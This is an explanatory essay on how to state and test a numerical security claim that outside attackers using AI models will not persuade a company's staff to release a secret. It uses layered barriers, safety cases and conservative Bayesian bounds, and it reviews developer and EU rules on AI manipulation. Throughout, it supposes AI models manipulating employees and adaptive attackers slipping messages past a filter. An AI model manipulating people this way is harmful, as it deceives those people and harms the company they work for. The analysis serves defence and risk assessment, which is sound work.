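> During 2027, outside attackers will send the company's 1,000 employees at most 100,000 messages. The attackers may use any AI model that the public can buy or download, know every employee's name and job, and change their approach when a message fails, but they have no accomplice inside the company. Under these conditions, the probability that the company releases the secret to them even once is below 1 per cent. We are 95 per cent confident of this.

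She expects about 50,000 attempts a year, so the limit of 100,000 leaves a margin. People often offer a much shorter assurance, that "the model is no more persuasive than a human". The table compares the two.

| Part of the claim | Complete claim | "No more persuasive than a human" |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The company releases the secret | Missing; the evidence is usually a shift of opinion |
| People exposed | All 1,000 employees | Missing; the evidence usually comes from volunteers |
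| Attacker | Outsiders with public AI models, staff details and the chance to adapt | Names the model but not who directs it |
| Number of attempts | Up to 100,000 messages | Missing |
| Period | 2027 | Missing |
| Tolerated probability | 1% | Missing; the human's own success rate is unknown |
| Confidence | 95% | Missing |

The short assurance doesn't specify which human is being compared, although elite debaters were much more persuasive than members of the public in the 2026 experiments. Even if the comparison is with the most dangerous fraudster alive, the assurance could be true and still not be reassuring, because an AI can make many more attempts. Suppose a human fraudster succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and has time for 500 a year. He has a 5 per cent chance of at least one compromise in a year. An equally persuasive AI that makes 50,000 attempts has a 99.3 per cent chance.

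The risk also depends on the period and the number of companies a security claim covers. A 1 per cent risk of compromise each year becomes nearly 10 per cent over ten years. If 1,000 companies each faced a separate 1 per cent risk from the same AI model, about ten would suffer a compromise, so the developer would need a much lower rate than any one customer does.

### An argument with three barriers

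To keep the risk of at least one compromise below 1 per cent over 100,000 attempts, the average success rate has to be below about one in 10 million. By the rule of three, a direct test would need about 30 million attempts without a success. The head of security could instead split the required protection between three barriers. An attempt would then succeed only if a filter let the message through, the employee who read it requested the secret's release, and a colleague approved the request.

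| Barrier | Highest failure rate | Attacks left out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | 1 in 1,000 messages | 100 |
| Employee | 1 in 100 messages that got past the filter | 1 |
| Colleague | 1 in 100 requests from employees who were fooled | 0.01 |

An expected 0.01 compromises means a risk of about 1 per cent. The calculation behind the table is

P(all fail) = P(filter fails) × P(employee fails, given that the filter failed) × P(colleague fails, given that both failed).

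This equation holds whether or not the barriers are independent. By the rule of three, about 3,600 tests could support the three limits, instead of 30 million, if none produced a failure. About 3,000 would test the filter, 300 would test employees and 300 would test colleagues.

#### Testing each barrier on the right cases

The saving depends on testing employees with messages that got past the filter, and colleagues with requests that fooled an employee. A filter removes crude messages more easily than polished ones, so the messages that reach employees are harder than average. In this example, most messages are crude:

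| Kind of message | Sent | Past the filter | Employees fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 99,000 | 10 | 0.8% |
| Polished | 1,000 | 90 | 20% |

If the company tested employees on a random sample of all these messages, it would find a failure rate of about 1 per cent, as the argument requires. But most messages that get past the filter are polished, and employees fall for 18 per cent of the messages that reach them. Even if the colleague's failure rate is one in 100, the risk over the year is then 17 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

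The right cases are also hard to collect. At the assumed failure rates, the company would have to test employees with about 30,000 messages to find 300 requests that fooled somebody. To find 30,000 messages that got past the filter, it would need about 30 million attack messages, as many as the direct test needed. A computer can run the filter on all of them without bothering anyone, so the method still saves people a lot of time. But each employee would still face about 30 tests, and might well become more suspicious after the first few.

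Testers could write the difficult cases themselves. They would then have to show that their cases are at least as convincing as the ones an attacker would get through.

#### Three bounds are less certain than one

Suppose each limit is a 95 per cent upper confidence bound, set by a method that sets bounds too low up to 5 per cent of the time. If the three tests are independent, we can have at least 0.95³, or about 86 per cent, confidence that all three bounds hold. If their errors are linked in some unknown way, we can have at least 85 per cent confidence, because the chance that at least one bound is too low is no more than the sum of the three 5 per cent chances.

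If one bound is wrong, the final figure may still hold, since another barrier may be better than its bound. But an argument that relies on all three bounds can't claim 95 per cent confidence overall. To claim that, it would need about 98.3 per cent confidence in each bound, which takes 37 per cent more tests, or roughly 4,100 for the filter and 410 for each of the other barriers.

#### What a shared cause does

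An attacker who takes over a senior manager's email account may get past all three barriers at once. The filter accepts mail from the account, the employee recognises the name, and the colleague sees a request that seems to come from senior management. The next table shows the effect of such common-cause failures when the company has measured the failure rates above by testing each barrier separately.

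| Shared cause | Success rate per attempt | Risk over 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10 million | 1.0% |
| Accounts for 10% of the employee's and the colleague's mistakes | 1 in 925,000 | 10.2% |
| Accounts for 10% of the filter's failures and defeats everyone | 1 in 10,000 | >99.9% |

The middle row uses the common-cause formula from the section on second approvals. In the last row, a tenth of the filter's one-in-1,000 failures lead straight to a release, so the company should expect ten compromises a year. The two people add almost no protection, however well they do in their own tests.

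Conditional tests, like the one suggested earlier for the clerk and the manager, would reveal this problem only if they included the shared cause. Many companies would hesitate to test staff with messages from a real manager's account.

### Safety cases

Engineers write arguments like this one as a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The complete claim goes at the top, with narrower claims about each barrier below it and the tests and other evidence for those claims at the bottom. A critic can then challenge a particular step, for example by asking whether the testers would have noticed every failure.

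*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, describes how Britain licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s. Two protection systems could each shut the reactor down, one based on software and a simpler one based on hardware. The original plan required the software system to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this, so the safety case's reviewers reassessed the whole plant. They found that a limit of one failure in 1,000 demands would be enough, partly because they could make a stronger claim for the hardware system.

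The regulators accepted the weaker figure based on how the engineers had built and analysed the software. Extensive testing supported that figure only after the regulators had licensed the reactor. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the protection as a whole was meant to fail no more than once in 10 million demands, the same rate as in the company's example.

Nobody had stated how confident the experts were in either software figure, or how confident the regulators needed to be. Britain's nuclear safety principles have since required independent checks to build confidence. A team separate from the supplier has to examine the finished software, and someone independent has to assess the testing. For the company, this would mean that the filter's seller should not be the only one to test it.

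More testing doesn't remove every doubt. Bishop and colleagues give the example of a system that handles 4,602 demands without failing, which supports 99 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below one in 1,000. That conclusion assumes that the demands were typical of real use and that the testers would have recognised any failure. An assessor who doubts either assumption should be less than 99 per cent confident, and another 4,602 demands of the same kind would not remove the doubt.

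### What a prior belief can add

An expert may have reasons to believe that a rate is low before seeing any test results. Bayesian reasoning combines such a prior belief with new evidence, but it normally requires a probability for every possible rate, which few experts can supply. Bishop and colleagues ask the expert only to name one rate, y, and say how strongly she doubts that the true rate is below it. If her doubt is x, her confidence is 1 − x.

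They then assume the worst that fits this statement. If she is right, the rate is as high as y. If she is wrong, the system fails every time. The overall chance of failure is therefore at most

y × (1 − x) + 1 × x = x + y − xy.

Doubt and failure rate have equal weight in this formula. To claim a one-in-1,000 overall chance of failure, an expert would have to be 99.91 per cent confident that the rate is below one in 10,000. To claim one in 10 million, her doubt would have to be below one in 10 million, and nobody could seriously claim that much confidence about people.

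The formula is more forgiving when the head of security applies it to the whole year instead of a single attempt:

| Confidence that the year's risk is below the stated level | Stated level | Highest overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1% | 15.85% |
| 95% | 1% | 5.95% |
| 99% | 1% | 1.99% |
| 99.5% | 0.5% | 1.00% |

If she treats the confidence in her complete claim as a degree of belief, the overall risk could be nearly 6 per cent, even though the limit in the claim is 1 per cent. If the board means that the risk must be below 1 per cent with every doubt included, she needs something like the last row.

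#### Adding test results

Even a short test without failures largely rules out the worst failure rates. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, an expert is 99 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in 2,000 demands. Before any tests, she can claim only that the chance of failure on any one demand is below about one in 95. After 50 demands without a failure, she can claim that it is below about one in 1,750.

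The improvement is quick because a system that failed every time could not have passed. The worst remaining possibility is a system that fails just rarely enough to have passed by luck. After n clean trials, where n is large, this case adds only about 0.37x/n to y.

However, this method never allows a claim below y. The expert has not said how her belief is spread between zero and y, so the worst case puts all of it at y, and no amount of testing can shift it lower. If the head of security is confident only that p is below one in a million, a billion clean attempts would not let her use this method to claim that p is below one in 10 million.

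She could start with a stronger belief. If she were 99 per cent confident that p is below one in 20 million, she could claim one in 10 million after about 74,000 clean attempts, whereas a 95 per cent bound from testing alone would take 30 million. But 74,000 attempts provide very little evidence about rates that low, so nearly all the strength of the claim comes from her initial belief. She would have to justify that belief in some other way, and Bishop and colleagues note that experts are very poor at judging such extreme probabilities.

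#### When failure may be impossible

Clean trials support a stronger claim if the expert already thinks failure may be impossible. Suppose she is still 99 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in 2,000, but also gives a 90 per cent chance that it is exactly zero. After 1,000 clean trials, she can claim a rate of about one in 31,000. Without the belief in zero, she could still claim only about one in 2,000. Enough clean trials can bring her arbitrarily close to certainty that failure is impossible, even if she first thought that impossibility unlikely.

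Bishop and colleagues think experts would find a failure rate of zero easier to justify than a tiny rate above zero, because a simple system with a checked design might contain no faults. The head of security could make a similar argument for employees who have no access to the secret, since a persuader can't get them to release what they can't reach. It would be much harder to argue that employees with access could never be persuaded to release it.

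Littlewood and Strigini draw the same distinction for good engineering practice, which may be evidence that a system has no faults but doesn't establish a particular failure rate. Similarly, a record that every employee has completed security training doesn't support a figure of one in 100.

#### From one attempt to a campaign

Bishop and colleagues warn against compounding their overall figure over many attempts. The figure includes uncertainty about the true rate, and any error in that rate would affect every attempt, as in the earlier examples of an uncertain p. Compounding the figure is cautious because it overstates the risk, but it could lead a company to reject an adequate argument.

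### What current rules ask for

Developers and regulators already have rules on manipulation by AI, but none of the rules below sets a numerical limit on the chance of at least one compromise.

#### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) added a level for harmful manipulation that September, and version 3.1, published in April 2026, describes it as exploratory. A model reaches this level if it could change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations so systematically and substantially that it could reasonably be expected to cause severe additional harm compared with a world without generative AI.

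Google DeepMind states this capability threshold in words. It doesn't say what average effect counts as "substantial", or what odds ratio in a study like the one by Akbulut and colleagues would reach the threshold. If a model reaches it, the company has to write a safety case and judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model widely. It may consider how widely people will use the model, but there is no required calculation or maximum probability.

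Google DeepMind may also consider what other public models can do. If a rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, releasing another one may add little risk. This is a reasonable way to judge one release, but the head of security needs to know the risk to her employees from all the models together. That risk could be high even if several developers each conclude correctly that their own model adds little.

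#### The EU's rules

The EU's Code of Practice covers harmful manipulation of large populations and of high-stakes decision-makers, but its definition gives no rate for this harm. Akbulut and colleagues point out that both the Code and the AI Act define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. The Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only if they cause significant harm or are likely to. "Likely" refers to a probability, but the Act doesn't specify its value, the number of attempts or the period it covers.

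OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how the company meets the Code's safety requirements. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyber attacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control over AI. It has no such estimate or risk tiers yet for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release suits many of these risks better than testing beforehand.

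The head of security could still copy one part of the framework, in which OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. Her own claim could stop holding if attackers sent more than 100,000 messages or if the company replaced its filter.

#### OpenAI after 2025

OpenAI's written rules on persuasion used to be stricter. Its earlier Preparedness Framework, a set of internal rules for severe risks, tracked persuasion as one of those risks. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the most serious level described a model that could convince almost anyone to take action. A model that could convince only one person in 1,000 would have fallen far short of that level, but it could easily be enough to steal a company's secret.

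OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced the tracked areas to three and left persuasion out. thezvi quotes the company's reasons, that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions across society, and finds them unconvincing. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would instead rely on its terms of service, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and monitoring for misuse. These measures govern use and don't set an average effect, capability threshold or probability at scale.

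OpenAI is still changing its rules. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that another version of the Preparedness Framework was coming. In October the company revised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Models should now help users make their own decisions, though CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that current models do not yet fully reflect the new text. This instruction may reduce manipulation, but someone would still have to measure how often models break it.

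A single credential theft may also be too small for these rules. OpenAI defines severe harm to include incidents that contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The company in the example could go bankrupt from a much smaller loss.

### The dispute over numbers

Some specialists doubt that security claims should have numbers. Cormac Herley has argued that claims of insecurity cannot be falsified. No observation could disprove the statement that an AI might talk one of the company's employees into releasing the secret, because even if nothing happens this year, it could happen next year. The advice that often follows, to add another safeguard, cannot be disproved either. Although a breach would seem to confirm it, years without one would not refute it, so safeguards accumulate and nobody can show that any of them was unnecessary.

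A numerical claim can be tested against what happens. If the complete claim and its conditions were true, the chance of even one release of the secret in 2027 would be below 1 per cent, so a release would be strong evidence against the claim. A year without a release would be much weaker evidence for it, because even if the success rate were 100 times higher than claimed, the company would have a 37 per cent chance of such a year. A clean year would therefore raise the odds of the claim against that alternative by a factor of only about 2.7, and only if the company would have noticed a compromise.

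Another objection is that an attacker's success rate changes as he adapts. A filter may have let through one in 1,000 messages last year, but that figure describes last year's attackers. If this year's attacker has a copy of the filter, he can test messages against it and send only those that pass. The filter then lets through every message he sends, and his overall success rate rises to one in 10,000, which would make at least one compromise almost certain over 100,000 attempts.

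Bishop and colleagues recall a similar dispute about software. Some experts once considered probability meaningless there, because a program that fails in particular circumstances will always fail in them. The reply was that nobody knows in advance which circumstances those are or when they will arise, and probability describes that uncertainty. Likewise, a story might be certain to fool a given employee, but it is uncertain whether an attacker will find it. Unlike a reactor's software, though, the employee receives inputs from someone who is searching for one that will cause a failure.

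Littlewood and Strigini report that some engineers they respect still reject numerical claims about design faults as a waste of resources and a temptation to self-deception, and want better working methods instead. Others have defended approving systems without proof of very low failure rates because such proof is difficult to obtain. Littlewood and Strigini reply that choosing between methods already involves a judgement about which would lead to fewer accidents, and that probability is the natural way to argue about that. They consider it a benefit of the approach if the calculation shows little reason for confidence in a system.

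The best way to account for adaptive attackers is to make the security claim conditional on their abilities. The head of security can calculate what would happen if an attacker had a copy of her filter, without knowing how likely that is, and ask testers who have a copy to try to prove her wrong. Their results would not cover attackers with abilities that the claim excludes, so she would still have to decide which attackers to plan for.

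Such a calculation can guide a decision even if nobody believes the original figure of one in 10 million. Once the attacker can always get past the filter, paying for a better one is pointless unless he can no longer always get past it. The risk would return to 1 per cent only if the approving colleague missed no more than one fraudulent request in 100,000, instead of one in 100. A person reading emails is unlikely to be that reliable, and the company could hardly test whether she was. The head of security might therefore stop releasing the secret by email and require anyone who needs it to collect it in person.
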